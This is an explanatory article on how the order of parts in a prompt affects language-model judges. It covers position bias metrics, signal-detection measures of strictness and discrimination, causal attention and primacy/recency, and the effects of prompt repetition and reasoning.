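# Order effects in prompts for critical evaluation by language models

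## What is an order effect, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now review scientific papers, grade answers and check the work of other models. A model that scores, compares or reviews work is called a *judge*. An *order effect* is a change in a model's output that comes only from rearranging the same parts of its input. For example, a judge may give a paper a higher score when the instructions move from above the paper to below it, even though the move adds no information about the paper's quality.

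Suppose a conference organiser wants a model to review a submitted paper. The prompt (the whole text the model receives) has four parts: a role, some instructions, the paper and a request for a score. Here are two sensible ways to arrange them.

| Place | Role first | Role after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You are a strict reviewer for a scientific conference." | *The full text of the paper* |
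| 2 | "Check whether the evidence supports the claims, and list any flaws." | "You are a strict reviewer for a scientific conference." |
| 3 | *The full text of the paper* | "Check whether the evidence supports the claims, and list any flaws." |
| 4 | "Give a score from 1 to 10." | "Give a score from 1 to 10." |

The two columns contain the same sentences in different orders, and a human referee would treat them as the same assignment. If a model tends to give the paper a 6 with the first order and a 5 with the second, that one-point difference is an order effect.

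The two versions are different inputs to the model. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which *Tampering with Large Language Models* (Overton, Robison and Sheneman, 2025) describes as integer identifiers for words, parts of words or strings of characters. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. In most current models, the computation for each token cannot use later tokens, so the model processes a paper differently depending on whether the role comes before or after it.

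Text also reaches a model through more than one channel. Most commercial interfaces have a *system message*, which the operator of an application sets, and a *user message*, which holds what the user types or uploads. A *role prompt*, which tells the model who it is to be, can go in either. Moving "You are a strict reviewer" from the system message to below the paper in the user message therefore changes both the order and the channel. A clean test of order moves each part only within its own channel. Even then, a word or two may have to change, such as "the paper below" to "the paper above".

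When a prompt in working software includes a role, the role usually comes first. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 prompt templates (reusable prompts with gaps for the user's material) from open-source applications. They used a language model to label the parts of each template, with 86% precision on a sample checked by hand. A role appeared in 28.4% of the templates, and where it appeared, it came first with probability 0.87. The directive, the sentence that states the task, appeared in 86.7% and came first with probability 0.65. Developers put the material to be processed near the beginning about as often as near the end. These figures describe common practice, which is only weak evidence that putting the role first works better.

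Other parts can also be reordered, depending on the judge's design. A pointwise judge scores one item, a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, and a list-wise judge chooses among three or more. When there are several items, their order is the obvious thing to vary. A rubric, or scoring guide, can list originality or soundness first, and another reviewer's opinion can come before or after the paper. The operator can also ask the judge to give its score before or after its reasons, and whatever the model writes first becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest.

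Order can have a large effect on pairwise judging because a slight advantage for one position can decide the winner when two answers are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers both by scoring them and by choosing a winner. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the same models regularly picked winners when asked to choose.

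### Primacy, recency and anchoring

The vocabulary for order effects comes from experiments on people, where *primacy* means the extra influence of what comes first. In *Forming impressions of personality*, Solomon Asch (1946) read 34 people a list of six traits describing a person: "intelligent", "industrious", "impulsive", "critical", "stubborn" and "envious". He read the same list in reverse order to another 24. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties held back his abilities. Asch argued that listeners interpreted the later words in light of the first ones, so that "impulsive" sounded like a merit in one list and a fault in the other. The effect in people may be modest, since a later study, listed in FORRT's database of replication attempts under *Forming impressions of personality*, found support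 for a small primacy effect.

*Recency* is the extra influence of what comes last. The term comes from research on memory, where people recall the end of a list well. *Anchoring* is the shift of a judgement toward a value or opinion shown beforehand. In the classic demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

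For language models, these terms describe where the influence lies, but they don't explain its cause or describe a fixed trait of a model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test on pairs of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them, and the first slot both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot in that test, in 273 of 329 cases. In Yagubyan's experiment, however, GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the answer labelled as first on 21 of 29 questions, though part of that may be a preference for answers from its own model. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* and also found that the direction varied between tasks for a single judge.

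### Counting changed verdicts

A judge's preference for an item because of the slot it occupies is *position bias*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of the practice, measured it in a simple way: swap the two answers, ask again, and count how often the result stays the same. Shi and colleagues wrote this down as *position consistency*, the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the same item in both orders:

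PC = (pairs with the same winner in both orders) / (all valid pairs)

A judge model compares two answers in slots A and B, then compares them again with their positions swapped. If it replies "A" and then "B", it has chosen the same answer twice and counts as consistent. Replying "A" both times shows a preference for the first slot, called primacy, while replying "B" both times shows recency. For longer lists, Shi and colleagues rotate the candidates so that each occupies every position once, and count the judge as consistent only if it picks the same winner every time.

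The *flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict changes when the order changes. With two orders, it equals 1 − PC. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, the verdict differed after a swap on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A flip rate leaves out the direction of the flips. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) give an exact relation between the two for multiple-choice questions. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options and measure how unevenly the answers are spread across the letters. This unevenness equals the flip rate multiplied by the *positional skew*, which is the same unevenness measured only on the questions whose answers flip. When a question's answer stays with the same option, it lands on each letter once and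 adds nothing to the unevenness.

Two hypothetical judges, A and B, each flip on 40 of 100 pairs, so both have a position consistency of 60%. Judge A flips towards the first slot 20 times and towards the second 20 times, while judge B always flips towards the first. Over all verdicts, the first slot wins 50% of the time with judge A and 70% with judge B. Some studies report only the distance of that share from one half, which would be 0 for judge A and 0.20 for judge B. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) does this, with values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The low value indicates little overall preference for either slot, but a judge that flipped often and evenly in both directions would also have a low value.

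Language models also change their answers when the order stays the same, which is a problem for all these counts. Interfaces normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the randomness should disappear, but on hosted services some of it remains. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four judges identical comparisons ten times, with the model version fixed, the temperature at zero and the reference answer always first. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, two runs disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of items. On items where the verdict of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed at least once, about 40% of the run pairs disagreed. These items are mostly close calls, where swapping the order is also most likely to change the verdict.

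An experiment that makes one call in each order therefore counts noise and order effect together. It needs a baseline, the disagreement between two calls in the *same* order, to set against the disagreement between two calls in *different* orders. The arithmetic is short. Let a judge prefer a given answer with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two calls in different orders disagree with probability

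p + q − 2pq

and two calls in the same order, averaged over both orders, disagree with probability

p + q − p² − q²

Swapping the order produces more disagreement than repeating the same order, by (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, verdicts disagree on 34% of trials after a swap and 30% after repetition. The four-point difference is due to the order effect and corresponds to a 20-point shift in the judge's preference. Because the difference is a square, a 10-point shift adds only one point of disagreement. For small effects, it is better to run each order many times and compare the average verdicts.

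A baseline of repeated runs can change the conclusion. Ok and colleagues compared repeats with reorderings for three closed GPT models. Disagreement was 1.7% on repeats and 1.6% on reorderings for the first model, and 6.2% and 6.7% for the second. Reordering added more disagreement than sampling error could explain only for the third, at 16.8% and 21.0%. A researcher who had run only the reorderings would have reported order effects in all three. In other cases, noise alone cannot explain the disagreement. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models that return a choice with probabilities attached instead of free text, along with ordinary models that had to answer with a letter. Swapping two of the three options changed as many as 72.6% of the choices for one of the ordinary models. Even a model that picked among three options at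 random would disagree with itself only about 67% of the time.

A judge can give the same verdicts every time a test is repeated and still show order effects. One that always picks the first slot would repeat itself perfectly but have a position consistency of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar pattern, though on two different tests. Ayyagari found that only 0.13% of its verdicts changed between runs on one benchmark, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second slot in both orders in 794 cases.

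Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. If ten runs on one item split seven to three, Yagubyan would count the share of runs outside the majority, which is 30%. Ayyagari would count the share of run pairs that disagree, which is 21 out of 45, or 47%. Ok and colleagues would count one changed item. Yagubyan's trials also shuffled the order of the two answers, so the average flip rate of 13.6% mixes noise with order effects and cannot serve as a baseline for either.

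### Strictness and discrimination

Flip rates suit tasks where a judge chooses between answers. Reviewing a paper raises a different question, because a role such as "strict reviewer" is meant to make the judge more critical, which can mean either stricter or more discriminating. *Strictness* (the opposite of leniency) is how readily a judge finds fault, whatever the quality of the work. *Discrimination* is how well its verdicts separate good work from bad. For example, a judge that rejects every paper is as strict as possible but has no discrimination. Strictness and discrimination together make up a judge's *critical stance*.

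Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, gives each of them its own number. Let H be the share of flawed papers that the judge flags (hits) and F the share of sound papers that it flags (false alarms). The function z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then, in the form that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use for language models:

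d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first number, d', measures discrimination. It is the distance between the typical evidence of a flaw in flawed papers and in sound ones, in units of the spread within each group. The second, c, is the threshold of evidence at which the judge flags a paper. The judge is strict when c is low or negative and lenient when c is positive.

Suppose a neutral judge flags 60% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones, while a judge given a critical role flags 80% and 40%. The third row adds a judge that really is better. The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of flawed and sound papers.

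| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Critical | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Better | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

For the neutral judge, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d' of about 1.10 and a c of +0.29. For the critical judge, the two z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d' stays the same and c becomes −0.29. The critical judge is stricter but no better at telling flawed papers from sound ones. It flags 20 more of every hundred flawed papers and also 20 more of every hundred sound ones.

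Accuracy alone can hide this, because it depends on the mix of papers. In a batch of 100 papers with 80 flawed, the neutral judge gets 64 right and the critical judge gets 76. With only 20 flawed, the neutral judge gets 76 right and the critical judge gets 64. An experimenter who tested mostly on flawed papers would wrongly conclude that the critical role had improved the model's judgement.

Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues describe two small ones, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of whether a request calls for a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) argues that a model with poor discrimination needs better training data or a different architecture, while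 one that discriminates well but expresses its confidence badly needs recalibration. The paper also found that changing the temperature, which by analogy should move only the threshold, moved discrimination too. There is no reason to assume that a role prompt moves only the threshold, so an experiment has to measure both.

Dong and colleagues point out that the value of c depends on the mix of examples in a test, so one can compare it between two prompts on the same papers but not between studies with different papers. The value also reflects any bias toward a particular answer word. When they reversed the wording of their question, so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant before, the apparent reluctance of four out of 16 models turned out to be largely a bias toward the word "no". A careful test of a strict reviewer would therefore include both "Is this paper flawed?" and "Is this paper sound?".

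Many reviews end in a score, so strictness can be measured by the average score and discrimination by how reliably sound papers score higher than flawed ones. A role that takes one point off every paper lowers the average but doesn't change the ranking. For judges that compare pairs of answers, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) fits a statistical model with separate terms for how strongly a judge responds to answer quality, its baseline preference for one answer, and the shift after a change such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric. The quality term comes from the consensus of a panel of judges, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the panel still appears to discriminate well.

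Measuring d' for paper reviews requires a fairly large set of papers whose flaws are already known. With 50 flawed and 50 sound papers, the neutral judge's d' of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.27, and its c has a standard error half as large. A shift in the threshold from +0.29 to −0.29 would be easy to detect. A rise in d' from 1.10 to 1.40 would be a worthwhile improvement, but too small to distinguish from noise. A study of this size can therefore show fairly easily that a prompt makes a judge stricter, but often can't show whether it makes the judge better at telling flawed papers from sound ones.

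## Why does a language model read the same prompt differently in another order?

Many order effects occur because a token cannot use information from later tokens. Others come from training, where models learn which positions tend to hold useful text.

### Causal attention, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer updates every vector with information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". The final vector of the last token in the prompt determines the first token of the answer.

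The operation that moves information between tokens is *attention*. For the token at position i, a layer takes four steps:

1. It computes a score for each position j, which is high when the content at j is relevant to the token at i.
2. It sets the score to minus infinity for every position after i.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero.
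4. It averages the information from all positions with these weights and adds the result to the vector at i.

Step 2 is the causal mask, and attention with this mask is *causal attention*. Because of the mask, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, in every layer. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this as

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t)

If the strict reviewer role comes before the paper, the vectors for the paper's tokens can depend on the role. When the model reaches the sentence "Our method is robust", it can use the words "strict reviewer" to represent "robust", and it may represent the sentence as a claim to check. If the role comes after the paper, the vectors for the paper are the same whether the next sentence is "You are a strict reviewer" or "You are a friend of the author". The vectors for the role then depend on the paper.

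In either order, the answer comes last, so the model can draw on both the role and the paper. But the order changes how the model has processed them by the time it starts to answer.

The mask allows an early role to change how the model represents the paper, but doesn't guarantee it. There is direct evidence of this kind of change in models that accept images, which convert a picture into a series of vectors and process them in the same sequence as the text. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) placed a question before or after an image in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They then compared the vector for each image patch with that patch's vector when the image appeared alone. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it. For the most affected patches, it fell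 to 0.62. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. Putting the question first changed the words the researchers decoded from the patch vectors from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase".

### What happens when the context comes last

Ok and Lee tested whether the blocked information matters for accuracy. Each test item had a passage (the context), a question and four options. They put the context either first or last in the prompt and ran both versions on 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four reading tests. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the context first and 54.54% with it last. The models did about as well with the context last as with no context.

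To choose an option, a model has to compare it with the passage. When the passage comes first, the vectors for each option can already include evidence for or against it. Those vectors contain nothing from the passage if it comes last, so the model has to compare all four options with the evidence when it reaches the single position where it produces its answer. Ok and Lee point out that a model could in principle do this, but the ones they tested did it badly.

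Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations and found little support for either. The first was that models do better with the context first because that order is common in the data used to train them to follow instructions. If so, the gap should be larger after instruction training, but across nine matched pairs it was 14.12 points with this training and 14.70 without it. Adding five worked examples in the context-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation was that models lose access to the options by the end of a long passage. When asked to repeat the options, the models reproduced 94.7% of them with the context last and 93.5% with the context first.

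Ok and Lee then changed the internal computation directly. They kept the context first but blocked attention from the options to the context, and accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%. The context-last order scored 54.54%, so the block probably lowers accuracy in some other way besides imitating that order. They also ran the context-last prompt with the options' vectors replaced by those from the context-first run, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the context raised it by 8.2 points. These results give the explanation good causal support, although neither fix closed the whole gap between the two orders.

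The problem seems to come from left-to-right processing in general, and causal attention is the most common form of it. FalconMamba-7B has no attention but still processes text strictly from left to right, and its gap was 18.5 points. The gap was 2.30 points in the Flan-T5 family, which processes the prompt without a causal mask, and close to zero in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can use later tokens within a block of text. Three older types of model without a causal mask had a gap of 0.02 points, but a remark in the paper's appendix suggests that they answered at close to chance, so their small gap is weak evidence.

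The gap was also larger on tests with longer passages. It was 6 to 7 points on the two tests with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Even the longer passages were only a few hundred words, much shorter than a scientific paper.

When a model judges a paper, a rubric is the closest equivalent to the answer options because the model has to compare each criterion with the paper. A role is less similar because the model can represent "You are a strict reviewer" without evidence from the paper, so putting a role first should do less harm than putting a list of criteria first. The experiment measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so the results don't show where a role or an instruction works best in practice.

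### Cutting the links to the answer

Abhinandan and colleagues studied the later stage, where the model produces its answer. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question before the image and 35.1% with the question after it. This score gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is correct. Putting the question first led to worse results even though it changed the model's representation of the image, as described above.

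To find out why, the researchers tested 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions. They blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time, in all 36 layers, and left all other attention in place. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Link removed | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
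| From the answer to the image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| From the answer to random text of the same size | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The order of the prompt changed which part the model computed its answer from. With the question last, the answer depended on the direct link to the question and not on the link to the image. With the question first, it depended on the link to the image instead.

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of a question that is far from the answer. The cuts alone don't prove this, because they removed only direct links, and information can also travel through the tokens in between. With the question last, the model presumably got its information about the image through the question's tokens, since cutting the direct link to the image didn't hurt performance. With the question first, it could likewise have got the question through the image's tokens. Before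 any cuts, accuracy on these 250 pairs was almost the same in both orders, at 57.6% and 58.8%. The experiment therefore shows that information takes a different route in each order, but not that this difference explains the eight-point loss on the full test.

Other results in the paper make the conclusion more plausible. Repeating the question after the image brought the score back to 35.0%. A short cue there gave only 29.2%, and meaningless padding left the score at about 26.6%, so the model benefited from having the full question near the answer. Four of the five models tested did worse with the question first, by up to 17.5 points on NaturalBench. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, which lets each part of an image draw on the parts both before and after it. It was also the largest of the five, so either feature could explain the different result.

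If text works the same way, a role placed before a long paper can affect how the model represents the paper, but it is far from the point where the model forms its verdict. A role placed after the paper is close to that point but can't affect how the model represents the paper.

### Why early tokens gain influence

The causal mask also gives early tokens an advantage that has nothing to do with their content. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third of each. In the second layer, the third token averages the three positions again. By now the first position still holds only the first token, the second position is half first token, and the third is one third first token. The first token's share of the result is

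(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%

The second token has 28% and the third has 11%. After another layer, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

The first token gains share because it reaches the end of the prompt both directly and through every token in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of causal attention layers, with bounded weights and no information about position, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even if attention isn't spread equally across tokens.

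For equal attention over a long prompt, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula. Let x be a position in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. The influence of position x on the final token is

ρ_H(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The case of two layers shows where the logarithm comes from. In the second layer, the final token averages equally over every position y. The vector at y is already an equal average of everything up to y, so position x contributes 1/y only to each later y. Integrating 1/y from y = x to y = 1 gives ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats the same integration.

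| Layers | x = 0.01 (near the start) | x = 0.5 (middle) | x = 0.9 (near the end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 2 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| H = 3 | 10.6 | 0.24 | 0.006 |

With a single layer, all positions have equal influence, so the value is 1 everywhere. With two layers, the first tenth of the prompt already has 33% of the total influence and the last tenth has 0.5%.

The formula describes only one effect. It leaves out the learned attention scores, which let a model pick out relevant text anywhere in the prompt. It also leaves out the steps that process each token separately and the residual connections that preserve a token's earlier content. For a model with 24 layers, the formula would give the middle of the prompt an influence of about 10⁻²⁶, and no model with that property could answer questions about a document.

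### Where recency comes from

Residual connections are the "adds" in step 4 above. Because a layer adds new information to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector, each token keeps some of its own content. Chowdhury models this by letting a share α of each new vector come from attention and the rest from the token's old vector. After H layers, a share (1 − α)^H of the final token's vector has never passed through attention. If α is 0.1 and there are 24 layers, that share is 8%, which is large for one token among thousands. Residual connections also weaken primacy, since most information then goes through the averaging step only two or three times instead of 24.

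The two forces together give a U-shaped curve, with high influence at the start, a spike at the very end and little in between. Chowdhury tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model. Before any training, the measured influence of each position followed the predicted ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. The U shape remained in the trained model, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

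In this model, residual connections favour only the last token, not the whole last paragraph. *Positional encodings*, which tell the model how far apart two tokens are, can extend the advantage to other recent tokens. One method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. Another, RoPE, rotates the vectors used to compute the score, by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can also reduce attention to distant tokens, though much more gently than ALiBi.

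Within one layer, the ALiBi penalty simply favours the nearest tokens. Over several layers, information can travel back in short steps, and the causal mask pulls influence towards the start. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with a penalty of m per token, influence after t layers peaks at a distance of roughly

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

With a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30. With a penalty of 0.5, it is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 46 after 30. Adding layers therefore moves the peak towards earlier text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards more recent text.

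Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from the untrained model made no difference to the curve. Before training, the vectors that RoPE rotates are random, and rotating random vectors doesn't favour any distance, so positional encodings of this kind can matter only after training. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect in trained models.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined the three forces in one theory and compared its predictions with trained models of up to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each layer relied on attention rather than the residual connection, and used this to predict each position's influence on the next token. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. A theory with attention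 alone had a distance of 0.62, because it put nearly all the influence on the first token.

This is strong evidence about influence, but influence isn't the same as performance, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work. Influence also differs from preference, because a judge influenced more by the first answer might favour that answer or might notice more of its faults. Shi and colleagues found that a single judge can favour different slots on different tasks. The judge's architecture is the same on every task, so architecture alone can't explain why the favoured slot changes.

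### Architecture or training?

Another account starts from what models have to do during training. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two versions of GPT-2 and a Llama model of about a billion parameters from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Both tasks used lists of 64 items. In one, the models had to recall the whole list in any order, and in the other, only the last few items, up to seven.

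Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, as people often do. Models trained on the last few items showed recency. When the researchers trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the start and end of the list best and the middle worst. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began from either end. Salvatore and colleagues see the U-shaped curve as a sensible adaptation to a mixture of demands, since real text sometimes requires information from far back and often what came just before.

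Recency follows directly from a task that rewards recall of recent items. Primacy is harder to explain this way, because the whole-list task gives every item equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of model on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which processes text from left to right and lacks a transformer's stack of attention layers, showed strong primacy. T5, which processes the list in both directions, did not; it was about equally likely to start its recall from any position.

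The comparison suggests that primacy needs both left-to-right processing and a task that calls for early items. It isn't a perfect test, since T5 differs from the other models in more than its direction of processing. A purely architectural explanation based on stacked attention is also hard to reconcile with the recurrent network, which shows primacy without the many attention paths that explanation depends on.

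Salvatore and colleagues also disabled the attention layers in which the first token received most of the attention. The primacy effect disappeared and performance on the whole-list task fell, but recall of the last few items hardly changed. The focus on the first token therefore seems to help the models do the task and is not just a side effect of the mask.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by training small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a short sequence. When the training data favoured no position, deeper networks were more biased towards the beginning. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions.

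Chowdhury's finding of a U shape before any training need not contradict this, because the studies measured different things. Chowdhury measured how much the final vector changes when an input token changes, whereas Wu and colleagues and Salvatore and colleagues measured whether a model retrieves the right item. The most reasonable reading is that architecture gives a model an initial bias towards certain positions, and training determines how much that bias affects its performance. The Llama model's near-perfect recall shows that training can remove most of the effect on a simple task.

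### Repeating the prompt, with and without reasoning

If causal attention is the problem, giving the model the prompt twice should help. Every token in the second copy comes after the whole first copy, so the model can use the entire prompt to represent that token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They counted a win or a loss when the difference in accuracy was statistically significant at the 10% level.

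When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. The threshold for a win or loss was loose, but chance would produce only a few wins and about as many losses, so the result is clear. The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came before the question, as expected with causal attention. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

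The largest gain was on a task the researchers designed for the purpose, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. When the prompt is given only once, the model processes the names before it reaches the request for the 25th. Gains on ordinary tests can be much smaller. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repetition raised a small Qwen model's average score on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

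Leviathan and colleagues then asked the models to think step by step before answering. Repeating the prompt now improved results in only 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. The researchers used fewer benchmarks than before, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

This is likely because reasoning has some of the same effect as repetition. Each token of the reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can relate the parts to each other at many positions instead of one. Ok and Lee's results fit this explanation. Asking their 21 models to think step by step cut the gap between the two orders from 14.72 to 7.47 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, it cut the gap from 11.84 to 1.97 points.

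Reasoning models, trained to write out their thinking before they answer, often repeat the prompt without being asked. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found that three open reasoning models began by restating the question in 71% to 86% of their attempts at school maths problems. Restating the question seems to help. When the researchers inserted a restatement into failed attempts, accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models, but not for a model without reasoning training.

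A reasoning model should therefore be less sensitive than an ordinary model to order effects from causal attention. It can restate the role and the criteria after it has processed the paper, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Experiments on models that answer immediately, including most of Ok and Lee's, probably overstate this kind of order effect in current reasoning models. These experiments are less informative about a preference for one slot or a tendency to stay close to an earlier score, because a model can carry these biases into its reasoning.

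Some of the effect of order may also remain after the model reasons, because the model doesn't change the vectors it has already computed for the prompt. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 12 models that accept images. Repeating both the image and the question raised every model's average score, by up to 1.7 points. The gain was about the same whether or not the models could reason first, while the gain from repeating text alone shrank with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain that reasoning adds new text but can't produce a new representation of the image that takes the question into account.

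A scientific paper falls somewhere between a short question and an image. The model can restate any sentence of it in the light of the role, but it can't efficiently restate all of it. Heavy copying also goes with poor results. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, a 2026 study of long inputs, *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports

 results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on maths problems hidden in prompts of 64,000 tokens. The model answered 55% to 64% correctly when less than 40% of its reasoning overlapped with the prompt. Above that level, accuracy dropped to 11% and then to zero. Hard problems may cause both the copying and the errors, but a reasoning judge clearly can't rely on copying out a long paper to make up for a badly ordered prompt.

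## Are instructions followed better before or after the material?

An instruction placed before the paper can affect how the model represents the paper, and one placed after it is closer to the answer, but the model's architecture alone doesn't determine which advantage is larger. Several researchers have tested this by moving an instruction without changing its wording, with conflicting results. They measured whether models answered correctly or followed rules, not how well they reviewed papers, so the results suggest whether a model judge will apply its criteria but not how strict it will be.

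### Moving the instruction

In *PromptPrism*, Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided prompts into an instruction, a question and worked examples, and moved one part at a time to the beginning, middle or end. They used a single text-generation task, with ten items and five versions of the prompt. They scored the model's text with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely it matches a reference answer, with 100 for an identical text.

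| Model | Baseline | Instruction first | Instruction in the middle | Instruction last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.2 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.8 | 64.1 | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12% above its baseline when the instruction came last, and the small Llama model scored 5% above its own. Jeoung and colleagues highlight these gains, but Mixtral scored 23% lower with the same change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 9% lower, although its scores didn't differ significantly between arrangements. All four models did worst when the instruction was in the middle.

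This is weak evidence for any particular order. The paper reports one significance result per model, apparently across every arrangement, including those that moved the question or the examples, so a significant result doesn't show that moving the instruction mattered. The gain for Llama was only 2.3 points, and its standard deviation was about 15 points if the paper reports deviations on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L also gives low scores to good answers that use unusual words, so a new order could raise the score just by making the model's wording more conventional.

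*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate. The researchers tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They placed a one-sentence instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box either directly before or directly after the problem, and averaged 64 attempts at each problem.

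The models usually did better with the instruction after the problem, but some did slightly better with it before. All the differences were below two percentage points. When the researchers reran the test unchanged, one score moved by 1.4 points and the other seven by 0.4 or less, so a small real effect is plausible. Switching to another version of the same problem set, which handled the figures differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models do better with the order used in training, but they didn't test this.

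One would expect a small effect here. An AIME problem is only a paragraph long, so the instruction is close to the answer in either order. The models also write long reasoning before they answer, where they can restate the instruction. The instruction is mostly about the form of the answer, so a model hardly needs it to understand the problem.

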